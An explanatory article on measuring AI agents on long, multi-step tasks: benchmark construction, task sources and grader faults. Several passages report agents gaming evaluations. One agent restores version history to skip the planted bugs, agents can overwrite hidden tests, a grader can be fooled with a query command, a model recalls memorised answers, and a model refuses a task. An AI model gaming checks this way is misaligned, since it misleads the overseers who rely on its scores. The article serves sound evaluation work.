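# How to measure what an AI model can do on long, multi-step tasks

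## What a score on a long task depends on

An AI agent is a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, combined with software that lets it run commands, open and change files, look at the results and choose what to do next. Developers, governments and customers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Some of these tasks would take a skilled person hours or days. People use the scores to help decide whether a model is safe to release or whether a firm should buy it, and to judge how fast the field is moving. The scores are harder to interpret than exam marks because they depend on much besides the model, and because people who use them for different purposes need different tests.

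Early benchmarks for language models mostly consisted of questions with known answers, such as GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions that evaluators still use. SWE-bench, introduced in October 2023, tested whether models could fix real bugs in public Python programs. In 2024 its makers and OpenAI had human reviewers screen the tasks, and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. The best scores on that set rose from 40% to over 80% in one year, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work, with 89 command-line tasks such as compiling software or training a model. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having a written instruction, a ready-made computer environment, a set of tests and a worked solution. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*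 (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same format for 46 tasks that typically need hundreds of steps.

### One agent, one fault

In January 2025 Anthropic published a walk-through of one attempt at a SWE-bench Verified task. The task was to fix a bug in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning. Its RidgeClassifierCV component crashed when a user set the store_cv_values option.

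The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file by itself. The software around it, called the scaffold (many writers say "harness"), sent it instructions, ran the commands in its replies and returned the results. This scaffold offered two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agent's environment was a computer with a copy of scikit-learn from just before its human developers fixed the fault. The agent received no overview of the program, but scikit-learn is public, and Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, think it safe to assume that models have trained on its code.

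The agent looked through the folders, wrote a short script to trigger the crash, ran it and got the error. It changed the source code so that the component accepted the option, then ran the script again to check. After 12 steps it submitted its work. A complete attempt like this is called a run, and the record of everything the agent wrote, did and saw is the transcript. Models read and write in tokens, each about the size of a short word or part of one. This scaffold would have ended the run once the text exceeded the model's limit of 200,000 tokens.

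In this case, a program then graded the agent's repair by running tests that the agent had never seen, taken from the human developers' repair. Brand and Denain describe two sets of tests: those that failed because of the fault and should now pass, and those that passed before and must still pass. The agent's repair passed both sets, so the task counted as solved.

Twelve steps is short compared with many of Anthropic's other successful runs, which took hundreds of turns and more than 100,000 tokens. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, nilenso's *Trajectory shapes* (2026) reports a mean of 77.5 steps for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 59.5 for GPT-5, over 730 runs each. Runs on the tasks of Li and colleagues averaged 88.9 minutes, 9.8 million tokens and 239 rounds of acting and reading the result. The time limit was 90 minutes, so a large share of them must have run out of time.

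### How a long task differs from a question

Each step in a run starts from whatever the earlier steps left behind, so a mistake can affect everything after it, whereas a wrong answer to one exam question doesn't change the next question. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs and sorted the failures by cause. In one of their examples, a web page loads slowly behind a pop-up, and the agent proceeds as if it had reached the right person's profile and takes all its later actions on someone else's. In another, an agent moving a database deletes the backup before the transfer has finished. The agent can recover from the first mistake by looking at the page again, but it can't undo the second.

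A long task also tests whether an agent notices its own errors, which a single question hardly does. The agent often cannot be sure its work is correct. Anthropic's model could not see the tests, so it frequently submitted failed repairs as finished.

There are also many routes to a correct result. nilenso found that Sonnet 4.5 typically began editing about 35% of the way through a run and spent much of the remainder checking, while GPT-5 read until about the halfway point and did no checking in about 40% of runs. They solved 43.7% and 36.3% of the tasks, respectively. A grader that expected one particular sequence of steps would have penalised one of them for the order in which it worked. Even a grader that checks only the result can be too narrow. In a simulated airline-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected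 answer, but Anthropic reports that the test marked it as a failure.

The number of steps in a transcript is a poor measure of how long the task was. Wang and colleagues distinguish the number of steps an agent takes from the minimum the task requires. By their count, buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a shopping site requires eight actions, so an agent that takes fifty has struggled with a short task.

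### The compounding model

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives a simple explanation of why agents fail more often on longer tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the task, its chance of finishing t steps is p^t. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% therefore raises the chance of finishing a 100-step task from 37% to 61%.

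Turned round, the same formula gives the length H at which success drops to a chosen rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent can complete a task of about 69 steps with a 50% success rate if its per-step accuracy is 99%. That length rises to 138 steps at 99.5% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can manage. Evaluators who measure this length in human working time instead of steps call it a time horizon. Sinha and colleagues' main conclusion is that a gain that looks trivial on a test of single steps can greatly improve performance on long tasks.

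The formula assumes, as Sinha and colleagues state, that accuracy stays constant from step to step and that the agent never corrects itself. In their own experiment, the first assumption failed. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The larger models were nearly perfect on the first step, yet even the best in that trial, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, so earlier errors made later ones more likely, beyond any effect of the growing length of the text. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect.

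The second assumption is wrong in a way that helps the agent, and this probably matters more for practical work. The agent repairing scikit-learn could run a script to check whether the crash was gone, so a bad edit would only have added a few steps. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and undoes nine in ten of those errors. Only one step in a thousand then does lasting damage, and the agent completes a 100-step task 90% of the time instead of 37%. Success therefore depends on the rate of uncorrected errors, which depends on how easy the task makes it to check and undo work, as well as on the model.

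*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of some 1,500 papers, treats independent compounding as a useful starting assumption that the evidence has not confirmed. It points to Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for upwards of 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered, with no clear link to how full the model's context window was. The formula would lead one to expect steady decay rather than this split between good runs and disastrous ones. An evaluator therefore cannot work out performance on a day-long task from accuracy on short ones, and has to run the long task more than once.

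### What goes into the number

Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of AI developers, has examined each stage of testing to see what affects the result. Its findings and the studies above give a sense of how much each part can change a score.

| Part | An example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Model | Li and colleagues ran 17 models, all but one in the same scaffold. The models solved between 0 and 13 of the 46 tasks. |
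| Scaffold | On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports that a change of scaffold moves GPT-5 by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. |
| Tools | nilenso found that about a fifth of GPT-5's steps failed, most notably calls to an editing tool that the scaffold did not have. |
| Budget | MiniMax M3's runs averaged 90.0 minutes in the tests of Li and colleagues, exactly the time limit. |
| Tasks | Brand and Denain estimate that 5–10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks are faulty. Five programs supply over 80% of the set. |
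| Grader | Grok 4.5 solves 28.3% of the tasks of Li and colleagues if 95% of the marks is enough, and 19.6% if it needs them all. |
| Infrastructure | The developer MiniMax, Epoch AI notes, reported a 23-point gap on a customer-service benchmark between two ways of connecting to its model. |

Infrastructure is the easiest of these to overlook because it has nothing to do with the model's ability. When Epoch AI tested companies that host models, some returned error messages or cut answers short, and a careless evaluator would record those as the model's failures. The number of tasks also varies. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines, and notes that the published result for GPT-5 covers only 477. A score of 75% on 477 tasks would be about 72% on the full set if the other 23 counted as failures.

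The parts interact, so each part's effect can't be measured once and then subtracted. The editing tool that GPT-5 kept trying to use belongs to Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, so its absence hurt GPT-5 but not Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with Brand and Denain's tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. Neither figure is the model's "real" score. Chen and colleagues think the most consequential open measurement problem in the field is how to divide credit between model and scaffold, and they found no controlled comparison that would settle it. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes a common form of this problem, in which developers change their scaffold, see a benchmark score move by a few points, and don't know why.

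### Three reasons to measure

Which combination to test depends on what the score will be used for. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends deciding this purpose first because it "shapes every decision that follows". Under the guidance, evaluators comparing models should always judge outputs by the same criteria, but the conditions under which the models produce those outputs may differ with the goal.

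Suppose a developer has finished a new coding model, and three people ask how well it repairs faults like the one in scikit-learn.

A safety official wants to know the most the model could do, since a determined user may get more out of it than an ordinary one. Underestimating the model is therefore the dangerous mistake. OpenAI worried that SWE-bench might underestimate models, and the benchmark was potentially relevant to its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* lists vague task descriptions, environments that break and tests that reject correct repairs, all of which can make a capable model look weak. The official should therefore have evaluators try several scaffolds and keep the best (work known as elicitation), allow a large budget, and read the failed runs for faults in the test. Preferably, the evaluators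 should plot how the score changes with the budget, which is called a capability curve.

A firm thinking of buying the product has little use for that maximum. It needs a score measured with the scaffold the developer sells, a budget the firm would be willing to pay for, and tasks from code like its own. It also needs a stricter grader than automatic tests, which can overstate how much of an agent's work is usable. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and found that code that worked often could not be used as it stood, because of thin test coverage, poor formatting or low general quality.

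An analyst who wants to rank a model against its rivals needs to test them all under the same conditions. SWE-bench keeps two leaderboards for this reason. One accepts any system, and the other runs every model in the same minimal scaffold, with only a command line, so that differences in score come mainly from the models. Epoch AI thinks a standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but recommends leading commercial products such as Claude Code for measuring what frontier models can do. Brand and Denain found that some models often could not operate the tools in their standard scaffold, and those runs counted as failures. When this happens, the ranking partly reflects how well each model suits the scaffold.

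Even with identical runs, the three would want different figures. Suppose the model repairs a given fault in 75% of attempts, and that attempts are independent. The analyst records 75%. The buyer, who needs it to work every time, may ask how often three attempts in a row succeed, which is 42%. The safety official asks how often at least one of three succeeds, which is 98%. The last figure is relevant only if the user can tell which attempt worked. Someone breaking into a computer usually can, because a successful attempt gives them access, but someone who asked for a repair and can't read the code may not be able to.

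## Building tasks that need hours or days of work

A designer starts by writing down what success on the task would show. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wants to know how well an agent can pursue goals in the world generally. *Desiderata*, its guide for task writers, explains that an agent that could finish many kinds of multi-day expert project would be hard to declare safe, even if evaluators had ruled out every particular attack they could think of. A task suits METR's purpose if success would be alarming or failure would be reassuring. METR therefore advises against the International Mathematical Olympiad, where a high mark may reveal little about practical work, and suggests a difficult bug from someone's own programming project instead.

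### Choosing what the tasks represent

A claim about what an agent can do covers more work than anyone can test, so the designer has to say what work the tasks are a sample of. *Time Horizon 1.1* describes how METR revised its task collection in January 2026, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and altering 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The estimated length of task that GPT-5 could complete rose by 55%, and the estimate for one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mostly because of the changed tasks and chance variation between runs. Most of the new estimates stayed within the old margins of error, but METR concluded that the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for selecting them.

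A usable definition of the tasks specifies the kind of work, the person who would normally do it, what that person knows at the start and how long they would take. For example, a designer can sample tasks from "repairs to business software that an experienced newcomer could finish in a day", but not from "hard coding problems".

METR also recommends a fairly even spread of difficulty and a variety of obstacles. If every task required logging in to a website, a small improvement at logging in would raise the whole score. Near-duplicate tasks distort the score in a similar way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so nine variants of a crossword puzzle count as three tasks.

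### What makes a task long

A task is long when later work depends on what the agent did and learned before. METR's typical example is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes another fault, and the new fault makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems takes a person a thousand hours, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts it as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one problem. Searching ten million words for a few facts can be divided in the same way.

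METR's guide discourages building a long task by artificially chaining short ones together, so that solving one yields the password to the instructions for the next. An agent that can do 95 parts out of 100 but gets stuck on an early one would fail the whole task, and the score would jump when a later model got past that part. The guide recommends including at most one large hard step per task and splitting any long task that divides cleanly in two. The ideal length is six to eight hours of skilled work, with an absolute limit of about 40 hours.

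This advice makes scores easier to interpret, but real projects lasting weeks contain many hard steps, and a collection without such projects can't show whether an agent would complete them. METR now faces this limit. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged collection as nearly saturated, meaning too few tasks remain hard enough to separate the best models, and METR labels its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

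### Where long tasks come from

Designers write custom tasks, have agents rebuild existing software, generate tasks automatically from working programs, or collect jobs that clients paid for. The figures in the table come from Kwa and colleagues, Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, and *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026).

| Source of tasks | Example | Number | Length and field |
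|---|---|---|---|
| Written to order | HCAST | 97 tasks in 46 families | 1 minute to 30 hours for a person; software, machine learning, cybersecurity, general reasoning |
| Written to order | RE-Bench | 7 tasks | 8 hours each for a person; machine-learning research |
| Rebuilding software | MirrorCode | 25 programs | Up to months for a person, by its makers' guess; from file utilities to cryptography |
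| Automated reconstruction | Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 30 of its 77 tasks | 3-hour limit for the agent; mostly science and engineering |
| Real commissions | SWE-Lancer | 1,400 freelance jobs | Software work worth over $1 million in total |

METR draws most of its measurements from HCAST and RE-Bench. In one of the shortest HCAST tasks, the agent looks up a fact on Wikipedia. In a task of about an hour, it has to infer from examples how to convert data between two formats, and in an eight-hour task, it has to get a thirtyfold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies. The RE-Bench tasks are open-ended research problems. In one, the agent gets a language model whose internal representations of words have been scrambled, and has to restore as much of the model's performance as possible.

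Designers choose everything in such tasks, so they can write a program to score each one and keep the answers off the internet. But the tasks are less realistic as a result. Kwa and colleagues note that their tasks involve no other agents, that a single mistake rarely causes failure, and that the environment mostly changes only when the agent acts. They rated the longer tasks for messiness on 16 features of this kind and found that, among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones.

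Designers can set a much longer task without inventing one by asking an agent to reproduce a finished program. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the launch of MirrorCode, a benchmark of this kind, in June. The agent receives a program's documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It has to write a new program that produces exactly the same output. The agent can run the original to check what counts as correct, so the designers, from Epoch AI and METR, don't have to foresee every question. Epoch AI holds back 34% of the tests on average, so an agent can't pass by storing the answers to the ones it sees. Grading takes place on a separate system without the original, so a submission can't secretly call it. Epoch AI also explicitly told agents to cheat, and none succeeded against the current set-up.

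One target, gotree, is a toolkit for biologists that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes that an unaided engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 produced a version in 14 hours, for $251, that passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Because of the one failure, the task counts as unsolved under the benchmark's rule. A run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

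The human times are guesses, MirrorCode's main developer, Tom Adamczewski, said on Epoch AI's podcast. A team could also divide up much of a 40-command toolkit once it had agreed on the common parts, so some of those weeks probably reflect the task's size more than its length in METR's sense. Programmers also seldom get such an exact specification. Adamczewski sees the benchmark as a test of what AI can do in software when people tell it precisely what they want. He expected the benchmark to be very hard, but models could already solve many of the early tasks before its release. At launch, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*.

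Li and colleagues automated task construction. They begin with a working scientific program, such as one that simulates how sound travels in a room. They choose which inputs to vary, run the program on nine combinations, show the agent six of the results and keep three for grading. The agent can't see the original program and has to write one that also gives the right output for the hidden three. Before accepting a task, they confirm that the original gets full marks on the hidden cases. This shows that the grader works, but not that six examples are enough to infer the rule, so they also have another AI model check whether the instructions give enough information.

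The 30 tasks built with automation may be shorter than their makers intended. GPT-6 Astra solved 24 of them, typically in 26 minutes and 37 steps. It solved only 13 of the other 47 tasks in the collection, nearly all of which people had designed individually. Automation makes tasks cheaper to build, but these results suggest that they aren't yet as hard as tasks people design individually.

Real commissions are arguably the most realistic tasks, because a client wanted the result enough to pay for it, but they often depend on knowledge that nobody wrote down. Kwa and colleagues tried a handful of requests from one of METR's own software projects. One consisted of a title and a single sentence reporting that a statistical procedure failed to reweight its data. A project maintainer finished the job in 20 minutes with full marks, while a skilled outsider took 113 minutes and got a quarter of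 the marks. Maintainers had to mark every attempt by hand. Writing out the missing background makes such a task fairer but less like the original job.

### Isolating one skill

All these tasks mix several skills. An agent doing research may fail because it chose poor experiments or because it wrote faulty code, and the score will be the same. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two by dividing the work between two agents. The model being tested, the Researcher, describes experiments in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (a chip for training AI models) and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in score should come from how well the Researcher chooses and interprets experiments.

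The separation holds only if neither agent does the other's job. The Researcher can't run experiments or see the Coder's code. If a description is too vague to carry out, the Coder must return it rather than fill the gaps, and its reports must not contain conclusions or suggestions. Two other AI models enforce these rules, one reading every description and the other every report. Jaffe and Sherburn also hired 24 human experts to direct the same Coder, without telling it whether a person or a model was directing it.

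They keep the eight real tasks secret but have published a similar one. In it, the Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The Coder then trains a small model on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts good-quality text in every language. A natural first experiment gives each language an equal share of about 55 million tokens. But the pool holds only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so the model trains on the Zulu text between four and five times. Depending on the result, the Researcher might repeat the Zulu text less often and use the space for German. The Researcher can use 40 hours of chip time for such experiments.

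The main score is the chip time the best human expert needs to reach a result, divided by the chip time the model needs to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 2.3, but this is based on only eight tasks, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

Dividing the work could lower a model's score, so Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do both jobs alone. It scored 0.80 alone and 0.84 when the work was divided between it and a copy of itself. The interval around that difference is wide enough to include a moderate effect, and they tested only one model this way. A different Coder could also change the scores.

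TasteVal also gives up some realism, because the Researcher sees a reliable score after each submission. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, but it is plausible because researchers at the frontier often have to invent their own measure of progress.

### Writing the specification

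Once the designer has an idea, METR's *Specification* recommends writing out the purpose, the starting environment, the exact instructions, the likely steps and bottlenecks, the human time required, and the scoring rule. Many faults are visible before anyone builds the task. The examples in this table come from METR's *Desiderata*.

| Fault | Flawed task | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Solution available online | Write an interpreter for Python, whose own code is public | Write one for a new and obscure language |
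| Dependence on a changing service | Get round the safeguards of the live ChatGPT service | Use an open model on the test machine |
| Shortcut to the answer | Train a classifier and submit its predictions, which the agent could write itself | Submit the classifier, and let the grader run it on hidden data |
| Answer easy to guess | Use computer forensics to answer a yes-or-no question | Use it to find a random string of ten characters |
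| Likely refusal | Undo a model's training so that it helps with crimes | Undo the training of a model that refuses to discuss maths |

Models can also refuse tasks in collections that look harmless. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight TasteVal tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated the result as missing rather than as a failure.

Hidden requirements are harder to spot by reading the instructions, because the designer reads them with the answer in mind. Designers also overlook missing files, because their own computers usually have them.

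### Trying the task on people and agents

METR's *Quality Assurance* rules require a trial for most tasks, in which someone other than the task's author attempts it with the same resources as an agent. The tester should be skilled in the field but know nothing about the solution beyond what is in the instructions. Testers record their progress about every half hour and save intermediate versions of their work, which evaluators can later use to start an agent partway through. METR also suggests using the end state of a trial in an automatic test to check that the grader gives it the expected score.

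METR accepts a shorter trial for very long tasks. The tester reads the instructions, explores the environment and describes an approach, and may work with hints or partial solutions. This can catch confusing instructions, but not problems that appear only days into the work.

Payment can distort the hours reported in a trial. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that a task's author and tester both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor believes the figures for that task were honest, but distrusts the arrangement.

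Agents and people find different faults in a task, and a quick attempt by an agent can save months. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, recommends giving an agent a sample task before building the rest. Jaffe and Sherburn first checked each written specification, then examined early agent runs for solutions that the grader wrongly passed or failed. Finally, a person tried to break the task and then to solve it. Designing and building each task took about 30 hours on average.

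Even so, some tasks still contain faults. People had completed each of METR's original 170 tasks at least once, but in its 2026 revision METR removed 15 and changed the definitions of another 40, together nearly a third of the collection. The usual reasons were a confusing description, an easy way to cheat or an error in the scoring. Li and colleagues also had to correct three configuration faults that stopped some tasks from producing any score.

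### Keeping tasks out of training data

A model that has trained on a task's solution may succeed without the ability the designer wants to measure. This problem, known as contamination, is the main weakness of MirrorCode, because models have probably seen the code of the open-source programs they have to rebuild. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed to rebuild some that didn't, so memorisation can't explain all the results. Epoch AI accepts that it may have helped.

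Screening is difficult because a model can reproduce the logic of code from its training data in a different form, which a search for matching text will miss. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of memorization in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*.

Keeping the tasks private is safer but requires consistent precautions. METR's *Task template* tells task writers to store their code in private repositories. Testers may use AI tools only if the provider will not train on their data, and when METR tests open models, it uses hosts that keep no record of the tasks. METR also sets aside a small group of tasks for adjusting the scaffold, so that evaluators don't tune it on the tasks that count toward the results.

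If tasks are secret, outsiders can't check them for faults the way Brand and Denain did with SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI compromises by publishing 22 of its 25 MirrorCode programs and keeping three private. If a model did much better on the public programs, there would be reason to suspect it had trained on them. However, only two of the 15 programs on the leaderboard are private, which is too few to measure such a gap well.

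### An invented eight-hour task

To test whether an agent can repair connected faults in an unfamiliar business program, a designer could invent a bicycle-hire firm whose billing program contains six faults. One assigns late-night rides to the wrong day, which makes the daily totals wrong and hides a second fault that miscounts free minutes. Correcting the second fault exposes a third, in the refunds. Because some faults stay hidden until others are fixed, six people could not divide the work by taking one fault each.

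The agent receives these instructions:

> The program in the folder "billing" calculates monthly invoices for a bicycle-hire firm. Customers have complained of wrong charges. Correct the program so that it produces the right invoices for any month. The file "tariff" contains the charging rules. The folder "checked" contains the invoices for January to June, which an accountant has corrected by hand. Do not change the format of the invoices. Leave your corrected program in "billing" and submit when you have finished. You have no internet access.

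The agent gets the 4,000-line program, a record of every ride that 2,000 customers took from January to June, the tariff, the checked invoices and an offline copy of the programming manuals. After the agent submits, the grader copies the program to another machine and runs it on the rides from July to September, which the agent has never seen. The agent succeeds if all 6,000 invoices are correct to the penny.

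Two experienced programmers try the task. The first passes after 7 hours 40 minutes. The second works for 8 hours 20 minutes and fails, with 31 invoices wrong, all of them for students. Under the tariff, students get 20% off and no customer pays more than £40 a month, but the tariff doesn't say which rule applies first. A student with £45 of rides owes £36 if the discount comes first and £32 if the limit does. The original program applied the limit first, which was one of the six faults the designer had planted. But no student had taken more than £40 of rides between January and June, so the fault didn't affect the checked invoices. The second programmer reasonably kept the original order, while the first had changed it on a hunch.

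The designer adds a sentence to the tariff stating that the discount applies to each ride, before the monthly limit. The designer could instead add a student with expensive rides to the checked invoices, but that would also test whether the agent can infer an unstated rule from examples, which is not part of the claim.

Six agent runs then reveal a shortcut. Three fail, two pass after hundreds of steps, and one passes in 11 minutes. The transcript of the 11-minute run shows that the agent opened the billing folder's version history, which neither programmer had thought to check, and restored the program as it was before the designer planted the faults. The designer deletes the history to remove the shortcut.

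The first two programmers now know the task, so a third tries the corrected version and passes after 7 hours 50 minutes. The agent passes two of six new runs, and the designer finds no shortcut in the transcripts. The designer then saves two of the programmers' solutions to test the grader, which must pass the third programmer's solution and fail the second's, which still applies the limit first.

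## Grading long pieces of work

A grader can pass work that doesn't do what the task requires (a false pass) or fail work that does (a false failure). In the bicycle-hire task, the grader tries the repaired program on rides from July to September, so it would falsely pass a program that still miscalculated 29 February. It would falsely fail a correct program that the grading machine cut off after a minute, since the instructions mention no time limit.

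Evaluators have five main ways to grade a long task, and they often combine them.

| Method | What it can detect | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Whether a program works on the cases tried | Cheap to run, expensive to write well | Passes incomplete work if there are too few cases; fails correct work if the tests demand one design |
| Check on the final state | Whether files, records or settings ended up as required | Cheap to run, but the designer must foresee every acceptable result | Passes an agent that did nothing; fails an unforeseen solution |
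| Credit for subtasks | How far an agent got | A separate check for each part | Rewards easy parts or a dead end |
| Rubric applied by a model | Qualities no program can check, such as a clear layout | Model fees, plus experts' time to write the rubric and check the model | Misses defects; overvalues polish |
| Expert judgement | Most things a skilled person would notice, including faults nobody foresaw | Skilled labour for every run | Experts disagree, and there are seldom enough of them |

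### Hidden tests

Hidden tests are the usual way to grade software, and SWE-bench Verified shows how they can fail. The best score on the benchmark rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

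In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, the tests for one repair to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, use a function called get_annotation. That name isn't in the task description, so a correct repair that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that was not in the description. A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other problems.

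About 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, are faulty, well above Brand and Denain's estimate of 5–10%. A model that failed only those 82 would score 83.6%, so differences between models near the top of the scale meant very little.

Some models solved faulty tasks because they had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter, edit_only, that the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Faulty tests increase the advantage from contamination, because a model trained on the answer can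 use the names the tests require.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. They differed most over tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a test that wrongly requires an operator meaning "is not one of" to return "false" for a number that isn't in the list.

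Both benchmarks take their tests from real projects, where programmers wrote them to check one specific change. Designers can instead write tests for the task itself. The company Datacurve took this approach with DeepSWE, a set of 113 original tasks whose graders, according to Epoch AI, check what a program does and not how it is written. Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 tasks from DeepSWE and 30 from SWE-bench Pro, and had a model judge whether each solution was right. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. The exact figures warrant some caution because Datacurve was comparing its own product with a rival and relied on a model's judgments, but OpenAI's audit found the same kinds of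 fault.

Designers can check before release whether their tests pass broken solutions or fail correct ones. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) refines its tests by running them on deliberately broken solutions, which should fail, and on the work of a solver that hasn't seen the tests. If that solver's work is correct but fails, the tests probably require something the instructions don't mention.

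### Checks on the final state

Many long tasks end with a changed database, website or set of files, and the grader compares the result with the one the designer wanted. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that such comparisons are easy to get wrong. They studied 17 widely used benchmarks and drew up the three-part Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Task validity means an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the designer wants to measure. Outcome validity means the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. The third part covers how the builders report results and admit weaknesses. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed in full, seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

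τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, contains requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The grader checks that the database is unchanged at the end. An agent that returns empty answers also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% that an agent built on GPT-4o achieved. The grader could avoid this by also requiring the agent to tell the customer why it refused.

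In CVE-Bench, agents attack websites with known security flaws. One type of attack makes a database pause and works out its contents from the delays. The grader only searched the database's log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even where the database would never execute it. This inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues found further faults in other benchmarks:

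| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (fast code for AI chips) | Test inputs varied in their values but not in their shape or memory layout | Overstated by about 31 points |
| WebArena (using websites) | The grader ignored irrelevant text around a right answer, and a model judge accepted empty replies | Overstated by 1.4–5.2% |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance software jobs) | Agents could overwrite the hidden tests | 100% possible without solving anything |
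| OSWorld (operating a computer) | Websites changed, which broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks | Understated by 28 points for one agent's browser tasks |

Running two trial agents would catch many of these faults. One does nothing and should fail every task, while the other carries out a known solution and should pass every task. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) grades with an agent that tries out repaired web applications in a browser. Because such a grader may give different verdicts on the same work, *SWEeper-Bench* tested it three times on the faulty and repaired versions of each of the 200 applications. It also tests whether features that worked before the repair still work. Zhu and colleagues recommend similar checks on anything the agent being tested should have left alone.

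### Credit for parts of a task

A pass-or-fail grade gives the same zero to an agent that completed most of an eight-hour task and to one that never got started. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the collection of 46 command-line tasks by Li and colleagues, gives credit for subtasks instead. After the run, a program inspects the environment and gives each subtask a score r between 0 and 1. Some subtasks are all-or-nothing, such as whether a service responds. Others earn a fraction, for example for a result close to the right number or for the share of game levels completed. Each subtask has a weight w, and the task's score R is the weighted average:

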